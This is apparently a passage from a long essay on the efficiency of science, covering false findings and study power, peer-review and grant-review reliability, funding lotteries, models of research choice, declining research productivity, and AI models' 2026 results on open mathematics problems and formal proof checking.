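Power is the chance that a study detects an effect when one exists, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it reports an effect when none exists.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with the usual false alarm rate of 5%. The 900 false hypotheses produce 45 false alarms. With 80% power, the 100 true hypotheses produce 80 correct findings, so 80 of the 125 positive findings (64%) are true. With 20% power, they produce only 20 correct findings, so 20 of the 65 positive findings (31%) are true.

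In the first case, more than a third of the findings are false even though everybody has worked carefully, which is to be expected when researchers test unlikely hypotheses. The share of true findings falls from 64% to 31% when studies are too small or measure too crudely. If researchers try several analyses and report the one that works, the false alarm rate might be 20% in practice, and the share of true findings would again be 31%, even with 80% power.

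Small studies are not always wasteful. Raising power from 20% to 80% takes a little over six times as many subjects, so the money for 1,000 small studies pays for only about 160 large ones. A third option is to run 700 small studies and use the rest to repeat each study that gets a positive result, this time with the larger sample.

| How the same budget is spent | True findings | False findings | Share true |
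|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small studies | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 160 large studies | 12.8 | 7.2 | 64% |
| 700 small studies, then a large repeat of each positive result | 11.2 | 1.6 | 88% |

The third plan gives up a few discoveries, but nearly all of its findings are true. Most of its first-round results would fail to replicate, but that would do no harm because nobody would rely on them until the second round. Tyner and colleagues likewise write that nobody knows the best replication rate and that the real problem is overconfidence in single studies. The waste comes from stopping after the first round, which research institutions often do because journals and funders have preferred new results to repeated ones.

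SCORE's replication rate therefore cannot show by itself whether the original researchers were bold or careless. If a replication detects 80% of true effects, a 49% success rate implies that about 60% of the original findings were true. Scientists would get that 60% if 9% of their hypotheses were true and their studies had 80% power, or if 27% were true and their studies had 20% power.

A bold hypothesis does not excuse missing data, unpublished trials, or an analysis that gives a different answer when rerun on the same data. Such an analysis contains a mistake or is incompletely described. These three failures are the clearest cases of avoidable waste, and fixing them takes more careful work and rules that reward it, but not great intelligence.

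### Errors in mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to worry about small samples, and a reader can in principle check every step of a proof. But until recently, people could fully check only a small part of the literature. Now AI can translate proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step.

The biggest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents turned the proof into Lean in 24 days. They found many errors, but the classification still holds after the repairs. Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. Axiom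 lists 34 departures from the published record as more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong, and Axiom's team proved it by another route.

*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared parts of that proof with the papers it was based on and established no mathematical error in either. In economics, Axiom's software found a gap in the proof of Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem about when two people can reasonably disagree. According to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Aumann had stated an assumption without proving it, and a Harvard economist had taught the theorem dozens of times without noticing.

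The classification and Fermat's Last Theorem are famous and closely studied by specialists, so they may be more reliable than ordinary papers. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released Lean versions of a much broader collection, which Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) puts at 27,939 papers. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 of these, about 4%, carry a note that the AI had refuted a key result. The theorems in one machine learning paper relied on an unstated assumption that a certain quantity reaches its minimum. The AI produced a counterexample, a curve that keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, and adding the missing condition repaired the theorems.

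The true share of faulty papers could be lower than 4%, because the AI may have mistranslated a theorem and refuted only the mistranslation, and nobody had yet asked the original authors when the collection appeared. The share could also be higher, because a true theorem with a faulty proof may not appear among the refuted results. Zeilberger (2026), a computer scientist whose paper is in the collection, learned from the collection that one step in a published proof of his was wrong and easy to fix. He thinks the referees missed the error because they read quickly and believed the statement, which was correct.

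An AI can also correct such a step without mentioning it, or prove something slightly different from what the author wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) therefore warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a passing Lean version does not show that the original written proof was right, so people still have to compare the two.

Mathematicians often have reasons to believe a theorem besides its written proof, such as worked examples or its fit with other results. This may be why so many theorems with faulty proofs turn out to be true. A clinical trial's result has less support of this kind, so if the trial's method was bad, doctors may have no other evidence that the treatment works.

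Checking also takes much less time and effort in mathematics. A proof should contain everything a checker needs, apart from the results it cites, so software can go through thousands of papers without new data. Checking a claim about patients or schoolchildren usually means recruiting more of them and waiting for the results, and a more intelligent checker would have to wait too.

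## Studies of peer review, funding and the choice of research problems

Before anyone can check a finding, other scientists in the same field have usually approved the work twice, first as a grant proposal and then as a paper for publication. Mistakes in this process, called *peer review*, seldom come to light because nobody sees what a rejected project would have found. Several teams have therefore run noise audits on it, giving the same work to different reviewers just as insurers gave the same policy to different underwriters.

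### Two committees for each paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which the organizers had two separate committees judge the same tenth of the submissions. The 2021 organizers repeated the test on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

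| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| The same, if both had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same, if both had chosen at random | 75% | 77% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The lower rate of disagreement in 2021 isn't a sign of progress, because 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews were counted as cases of agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

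Many papers were borderline, and either decision on them was reasonable. If a near miss in one committee and a bare pass in the other count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16%. But the committees agreed least on the papers they liked best. One picked 29 for special prominence at the conference and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

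Cortes and Lawrence later looked up citations to the 2014 papers. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations after seven years. Among the rejected papers they could trace to another journal or conference, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. The reviewers could apparently recognize weak papers but not rank good ones. However, citations are a rough measure of merit, and scores and citations would be less closely related among accepted papers anyway, because those papers had all passed the same review.

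Part of the problem may be that a paper has no single level of merit. When co-authors ranked their joint papers in 2021, they disagreed about a third of the time, though they presumably knew the work better than any reviewer.

### Reviewers of grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends tens of billions of dollars a year on research, mostly through competitive grants. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers. The *reliability* of the scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from the applications and not from the reviewers, was zero, the same as for random scores, with a margin of error up to 0.14.

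However, all 25 applications had actually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When zero may not be zero* that reviewers' scores look less reliable when researchers test them only on the best proposals, just as height would be a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players because they are all tall. They found that across the full range of applications to the NIH and another American reviewing body, the average score of a few reviewers had a reliability above 0.6.

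A much larger set of applications gives similar figures. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer was between 0.18 and 0.29, and that of an application's average score was between 0.50 and 0.65. If one reviewer's reliability is $r$, the average of $k$ independent reviewers has reliability

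$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.29$, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.55, and eight reviewers are needed to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. With $r = 0.18$, 14 are needed. The NeurIPS results fit the same formula. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, about what three reviewers per committee would produce if each had a reliability of 0.3.

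Adding reviewers would therefore help but take more time, and choosing better ones may not help much. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from some reviewers consistently disagreeing with their colleagues more than others did. Reviewers the funders had picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed roughly 15% more than ordinary panel members. That may not be a fault, since specialists can notice different strengths and weaknesses in the same proposal.

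Discussion does not solve the problem either. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement in the simulated NIH panels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.08 before the reviewers met, and afterwards it was 0.67 within each panel but −0.05 between panels. The members of each panel had come to share an opinion that another panel would not have reached. In the groups that solved Wason's card problem, by contrast, anyone who saw the answer could prove it to the others.

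Low agreement among reviewers also limits how well scores can predict results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even among researchers with similar records. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reanalysed the best-scoring fifth of those grants and found that scores within that group were a poor guide to which would do well. A funder that can fund only one application in ten makes most of its hard choices within that group.

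As with other judgements whose results nobody records, a machine could make the scores consistent more easily than it could make them accurate.

### The cost of applying

Australia's main medical research funder received 3,727 proposals in March 2012, of which it accepted about one in five. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed the applicants and estimated that each proposal took 34 working days. The total was 550 working years, or about nine months for every grant awarded. That time was worth AU$66 million in salaries, equal to 14% of the money on offer.

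Among the Australian applicants, spending longer on a proposal did not improve its chances. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found the same among American astronomers and psychologists, who spent about 170 hours per proposal. The extra time may still have helped, because people with weaker ideas or less experience may need longer to write a passable proposal. The Australian figures also rely on applicants' memories and cover only the 285 who supplied their proposal numbers.

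Some of the work on a grant application is useful even if the application fails. According to *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, applicants spend about 14% of their application time on background reading and early data analysis, and another 14% on designing the research. They spend most of the rest on making the case for funding, preparing budgets and doing paperwork.

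*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) explains why applicants spend so much effort on proposals. In its model, each scientist has an idea of value $v$ and chooses how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more effort, but less if the idea is good, so the competition can separate good ideas from bad ones. Suppose the panel judges perfectly and can fund the best 15% of ideas. Applicants just below the cutoff would work a little harder to get above it, so the standard rises until the weakest successful applicant has spent as much effort as the grant is worth.

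Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative figures let ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, with good ones rare. For a perfect panel, their formulas then give these averages per funded project:

| Share of ideas funded | Value of the research | Value of the research time lost to proposals | Net gain | Net gain if a grant also brings prestige worth 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
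| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |

As funding gets scarcer, the winning ideas get better, but the effort spent finding them grows faster than their quality. Prestige makes this worse because scientists will work to win it even though it adds nothing to science. Under some conditions, the funder would do more good by giving out the money at random.

These figures come from assumptions, not data, and they seem too high. The model implies that applicants use up 58% to 78% of the value of the research they are competing for, while the Australian survey valued their time at 14% of the budget. Salaries may understate what the lost research was worth, and the survey left out the reviewers' time, but these two factors would have to explain a large difference. The model is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size.

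It also suggests why shorter forms may not save time. When the Australian funder simplified its application, the proposals got shorter, but applicants spent more time on them on average, and the total time rose to 614 working years. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes a more successful Australian scheme, whose applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and heard the result within eight weeks. But its grants were only about a ninth as large, so applicants may still have spent more time per dollar.

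### Drawing lots

If reviewers can weed out bad proposals but cannot rank good ones, a funder could ask them only to remove the weaker applications, then choose among the rest by lottery. Pier's team suggested this for the NIH, according to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018).

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, funding 15% of ideas through a lottery among the best 45% gives the same average gain per grant as funding all 45%. Compared with funding the best 15% directly, the lottery lowers the value of the typical winning project from 0.81 to 0.66, but scientists waste so much less effort that the net gain rises from 0.18 to 0.28.

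Several funders now do this, including the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council. The British Academy began a trial in 2022 with its small grants for the humanities and social sciences, partly to reduce its assessors' work, and has since extended the trial. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards of up to £10,000 from more than 1,200 applications.

*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that after four rounds of a grant lottery, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. This was probably because people who had expected to lose under the old system were now willing to apply. The old assessors' choices may not have been the obstacle, since an analysis of rounds before the lottery, described in *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding* (Campus Morning Mail), found that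 random allocation would not have changed the share of awards by ethnicity or gender. There was no comparison group, so other changes over those years could also have played a part.

If applications rise but the budget stays the same, each applicant's chance falls and more people write proposals that go unfunded. A simple lottery also gives an outstanding proposal the same chance as one that barely qualified. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticizes existing lotteries for this and argues that a funder should never support a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

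Another advantage of lotteries is that they turn funding into an experiment. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared winners and losers of the New Zealand draw, who differed only by luck. But they followed just 88 researchers for about four years, enough to detect only a large effect. A big funder could settle questions about the effects of funding by drawing lots among a few thousand applicants.

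### Longer and more flexible grants

How a grant is designed may matter as much as who gets it. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. A standard NIH grant funds a project described in advance for three to five years, and renewal depends on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, funds people rather than projects for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review.

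The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison with other scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 of its investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers most resembled those of future Hughes investigators, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date. The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from this comparison, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, meaning papers cited less than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

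This method's weakness is that it can match scientists only on what is in the records. The Institute's selectors may have seen promise that publications did not yet show, in which case some of the gain would have come without the grant. Its investigators also received more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from freedom and patience. Even if half the gain had other causes, the rest would be large compared with what most reforms of peer review could offer.

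### Star scientists and lost mathematicians

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this on 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. They compared each scientist's fields with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about a fifth less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published over 8% more, and within about five years this had offset the decline. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

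Few of the stars could have blocked newcomers directly, for example by editing a journal. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure in that person's own field. They also stayed away after the death if the star's collaborators were close-knit or controlled funding and journals. So good ideas went unpursued even though there were already scientists who could have pursued them. The study doesn't show that the fields would have been better off without their stars, who had often created them.

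Other people never become scientists. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) followed about 4,700 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Higher scorers later published more mathematics papers, with 2.6% more for each extra point out of 42. But contestants from low-income countries published about a third fewer papers than those from rich countries with the same score, and received less than half as many citations.

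Some of them presumably became engineers or bankers and did valuable work, so their leaving mathematics wasn't always a loss to the world. But the comparison covers only teenagers whom somebody had already found, taught and sent to an international contest, and a poor country is likely to miss many more. This supports the earlier objection that most of the 100 billion people in Cannell's argument never had the chance to show such ability.

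### Who should work on what

A field can go wrong if everyone works on the same thing, even with the right people and enough money. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) pointed out that a group of scientists may do better if some pursue approaches they think are probably mistaken.

Suppose that ten researchers want to solve a problem. Approach A has a 70% chance of being the right one and approach B a 30% chance, and exactly one of them is right. Each person working on the right approach has an even chance of finding the solution. With $a$ people on A and $b$ on B,

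$$\text{chance of a solution} = 0.7\,(1 - 0.5^a) + 0.3\,(1 - 0.5^b)$$

If all ten researchers want to be on the approach most likely to be true, they all choose A, and the chance of a solution is just under 70%. If they instead want credit, and all of it goes to whoever finishes first, ten people on A have an expected credit of 0.07 each, while the first to switch to B can expect 0.15. Others follow until switching no longer raises their expected credit.

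| People on A and B | Chance of a solution | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 70% | 0.070 | – |
| 8 and 2 | 92% | 0.087 | 0.113 |
| 7 and 3 | 96% | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| 6 and 4 | 97% | 0.115 | 0.070 |

The credit-seekers settle with seven people on A and three on B, because no one gains by switching. Someone who moved from A would be the fourth person on B and would get only 0.070, and someone who moved from B to A would get very slightly less than before. Seeking credit has raised the chance of success from 70% to 96%, close to the maximum of 97%.

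Selfless scientists would do at least as well as selfish ones. A researcher who wanted the group to succeed, and did not mind being wrong, would go wherever one more person helped most, and ten such researchers would reach the best split. The example shows only that competition for credit can achieve much of what a planner would, provided the researchers know the odds and can see what others are doing.

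Michael Strevens (2003) used this kind of reasoning to explain why science gives almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Finding the same thing twice adds little, so society gains by rewarding scientists for the chance that they will be first. Giving credit this way also encourages scientists to rush, which may be one reason so many findings fail to replicate.

The result depends on what earns credit. Suppose working on A also earns 0.05 in credit for routine papers, whether or not anyone solves the problem. Then two of the three people on B do better by returning to A, and the chance of a solution drops to 85%. A university that counts papers when deciding promotions may offer a similar reward.

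Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated groups of scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other, and found that groups whose members saw fewer of each other's results were slower but more often right. When everyone saw all the results, a run of bad luck could make the whole group abandon the better method, and nobody then collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Zollman later gave the example of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

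Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) showed that Zollman's effect, in which more communication does harm, appears only when the problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are nearly equal and each scientist has little data. These models therefore show how sensible people can produce a bad result together, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### How scientists choose in practice

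Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015) tried to measure how scientists choose research problems in biomedical chemistry. They treated the field as a network in which each point is a molecule and each link is a published relationship between two molecules. They analyzed millions of papers and patents from a 30-year period and found that scientists mostly tested links close to well-known molecules, and that their choices became more cautious over time.

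The team then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network and counted how many experiments each one needed to uncover a given share of the links. The scientists' actual strategy was efficient when a field was new, because important molecules are a good place to start, but far from efficient once the field had matured. At that stage, strategies that took more risks and tested less familiar combinations found new links much faster. Publishing failed experiments would also have saved others from repeating them.

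This evidence is unusual because it compares a whole community with a calculated alternative. But the comparison treats every link as equally valuable. If a new fact about insulin helps more patients than one about an obscure compound, researchers are partly right to stay close to insulin. The simulation also has the existing links built in, so it can assume that a failed experiment uses few resources and settles whether a link exists, while a real experiment may fail because somebody did it badly.

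Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) found that the most cited papers receive a larger share of citations as a field grows, which is another sign of caution. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it produced 100,000. Across 241 subjects, the list of most cited papers changed more slowly in larger fields. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too many papers to read rely on the well-known ones, so new ideas have trouble getting noticed.

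A stable list could also mean that a field has got its foundations right and no longer needs to replace them. We can't tell from citations which explanation is correct. But people can't read 100,000 papers a year, and a machine could be very different in this respect.

### Falling output per researcher

If institutions have been getting worse, each researcher should be achieving less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from a simple identity:

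$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity by this measure therefore fell by a factor of 18. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while economic growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

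Worse institutions can explain only part of a fall that large. If researchers wasted none of their effort in the 1930s and waste half of it now, that accounts for a factor of 2 in a 41-fold fall. Even if waste had risen from nothing to the seven eighths that Glasziou and Chalmers calculated for health research, it would account for a factor of 8 and leave a fivefold fall unexplained. The explanation also fits chips poorly, because chipmakers compete fiercely and don't need a grant committee's permission to try something.

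A better explanation is that the problems have become harder. Easy discoveries tend to come first, and later researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. Benjamin Jones (2009) found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialized and more likely to work in teams, as one would expect if the amount to learn was growing.

The number of researchers also affects output per researcher. In the example with two approaches, ten well-organized researchers already have a 97% chance of solving the problem. Ten more can add at most three percentage points, so output per researcher falls by almost half, even though the problem is no harder and everyone works just as well.

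The fall also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling a chip's transistors from 2,000 to 4,000 counts the same as doubling them from two billion to four billion. By 2014 chips had around three million times as many transistors as in 1971, so the number added per researcher had risen more than 100,000-fold. Percentages make sense for an economist because living standards grow by percentages. But a fall in this measure is not evidence that researchers have become less able or less well organized.

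The Hughes study and the research on stars compare arrangements that existed at the same time, and they suggest that science could still get considerably more from the people it has. But a better arrangement would bring a one-time gain, while research productivity would keep falling. At the rate Bloom and colleagues measured for the American economy, it halves about every 13 years, so a reform that doubled every researcher's output would offset about 13 years of decline.

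## Machine results on problems that researchers had left open

Falling output per researcher could mean that the remaining problems are too hard for people, or that people have overlooked many they could solve. It used to be hard to tell which, because the only way to prove that an open problem could be solved was to solve it. In 2026 AI models began to solve dozens of long-open problems in mathematics. They had learned from the same literature that mathematicians read, so their results help show how much people had missed.

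### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two relied on.

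*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had not solved. The model made progress on 372, solving 63% of these completely and special cases of another 27%. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, and 14 proofs besides the withdrawn ones had needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics. The model therefore made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6%.

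OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Each took about three hours of computing on average.

Eight weeks earlier, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers had written in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that language models could not yet be better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have produced a flood of results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. Models have since produced such a flood, although they could do so without being better than people at everything.

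### A third of the best-known problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found a half-life of about 100 years for notable conjectures, but noted that biases probably distort the figure. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.35 of 100 problems in six months, so the recent pace was roughly 90 times faster.

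Counterexamples, single objects that disprove a general claim, make up only 21% of the October results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they account for a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The first famous AI results had suggested that machines were mainly good at searching through candidates, because many of them were counterexamples. In July 2026, for instance, people announced disproofs of two conjectures that were 30 and 153 years old, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

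The difference between a fifth and a quarter means little, because whether something counts as a counterexample can depend on how one phrases the question. Gowers's example is the theorem that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of three primes. One could describe its proof as finding a number beyond which the rule never fails, but nobody would call that number a counterexample.

### What the proofs needed

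One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out only thin regions at the edges, which get narrower farther along the strip. The model gave a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and so, by symmetry, that none in the strip has a real part below 1/8.

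The number of primes below $x$ therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For the primes below 10⁸⁰, of which there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷, the October result limits the error to about 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰.

Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered a result like this "complete science fiction". But the method is not especially strange. Leech and colleagues report that it uses one new technique for counting primes, but that the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They quote one reader who thought there was "nothing much" original in it. The result took more than the usual single prompt, and presumably far more computing.

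Roman Sauer recognized his own work in two other solutions. His favourite trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. The model used the trick, and two papers based on it, to solve problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. The trick was already in print, but even Sauer, its inventor, had not seen that it would work on these problems.

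Another open question was whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the same question for whole-number solutions in 1970. To extend the answer to fractions, they wanted a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof avoids the need for such a formula. Existing tools were not enough, however, and the proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

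A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, produced it with the company's internal Claude models and posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean instead of an ordinary paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) puts the code at 17 million lines. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has since confirmed that the proof is correct.

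Gary Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the models for months, and says that current AI could not have done the work alone. He puts the proof at 250,000 pages and notes that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it. At five minutes a page, reading it would take about ten years of full-time work. Until somebody extracts the argument, nobody can tell whether it needed new ideas or a very long combination of old ones. The length doesn't settle this, since a formal proof spells out steps that a mathematician would skip.

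Some problems listed as open had already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, then deleted the post. The model had found solutions already in the literature, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, explained that he marked a problem as open when he did not know of a solution. The episode is evidence of a human shortfall, because people had solved the problems and even a specialist who tracked them did not know.

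### Neglect, difficulty or volume

There are three possible explanations for the machines' success, and they predict different things.

The first explanation is that too few people had tried to solve these problems. Mathematics has far more questions than anyone can work on, and the website Left to Solve lists 57,410. If neglect is the explanation, machines should do best on obscure problems, and their progress should slow once they have worked through the neglected ones.

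Another possibility is that people could not have found these proofs. If so, machines should also solve problems that many able people have failed to solve, with proofs that are too long or draw on too many fields for one person to find.

Or machines may have succeeded simply by making so many attempts that some were bound to work. If so, each success should come with a great many failures, and weaker models should do nearly as well given enough attempts.

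Neglect alone does not explain the results on famous problems. Many mathematicians know about the problems that papers mention often, yet a third of the top 100 were solved in six months. Leech and colleagues report that the October release also includes apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models had ranked by importance. That is 18%, twice the share of all 4,000 problems on which the model made any progress. Some problems on the list overlap, so one proof may count more than once. Important problems also tend to have more published work around them, which gives a model more to combine. Still, if neglect were the main explanation, the important problems should have been harder for the model than the others.

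The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had said for decades that solving it would be a sign of dangerously capable machines, whereas AI's earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to suit it.

Volume is harder to assess, because OpenAI has published little about the attempts that failed. When it announced ten earlier results in August, it did not say how many problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026). The October figures at least include the number of problems. The table below assumes one attempt per problem and equal effort on successes and failures. It uses very rough estimates by Leech and colleagues that three hours of computing costs $100 to $1,000 and uses 1 to 20 million tokens (each about three quarters of a word).

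| | One attempt | Each problem with progress | Each full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Hours of machine time | 3 | 32 | 51 |
| Computing cost | $100–$1,000 | $1,100–$11,000 | $1,700–$17,000 |
| Hours a person would need to say as many words | 80–1,700 | 900–18,000 | 1,400–28,000 |

A mathematician who settled a long-open problem every 51 working hours would be the most productive in history. OpenAI may have run the same prompt many times on each problem, and the table would not show those extra runs. But even with 100 runs per problem, a full solution would take about two and a half working years of machine time, and many of these problems had been open for decades.

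The last row fits the volume explanation better. To reach a full solution, the machine produces as many words as a person could by thinking aloud full-time for between eight months and 14 years. The comparison is loose because people don't do all their thinking in words, but it suggests that much of the machine's advantage could come from speed.

Speed alone is not enough, however. Fast, cheap models were widely available in 2025, when GPT-5's supposed solutions turned out to come from old papers. As late as June 2026, the best model got only six or seven of ten research-level questions right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Between June and October, the results changed far more than the number of attempts a company could afford, so the models themselves must have improved.

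The readable proofs suggest a fourth account, which combines parts of the first two. On this account, mathematicians had given the problems attention but had overlooked some combinations of tools, because each of them knows only a few fields well. Sauer's trick and the result on the zeta function both fit this explanation. If it is right, a mathematician with the right pair of specialities could have found some of these proofs, and the shortfall lay in how knowledge was spread among people. The explanation may not apply to the full Riemann hypothesis.

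### Choosing experiments in AI research

Unlike mathematicians, who can try ideas on paper, most scientists have to ration their experiments. A test that limits the number of experiments therefore helps to show whether good results come from judgement or from many attempts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built such a test from eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist malicious prompts.

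The model or person under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI model, the same one for everybody, writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI, and up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had at least two attempt each task, and kept the best attempt as the yardstick. They then measured

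$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{processor hours the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

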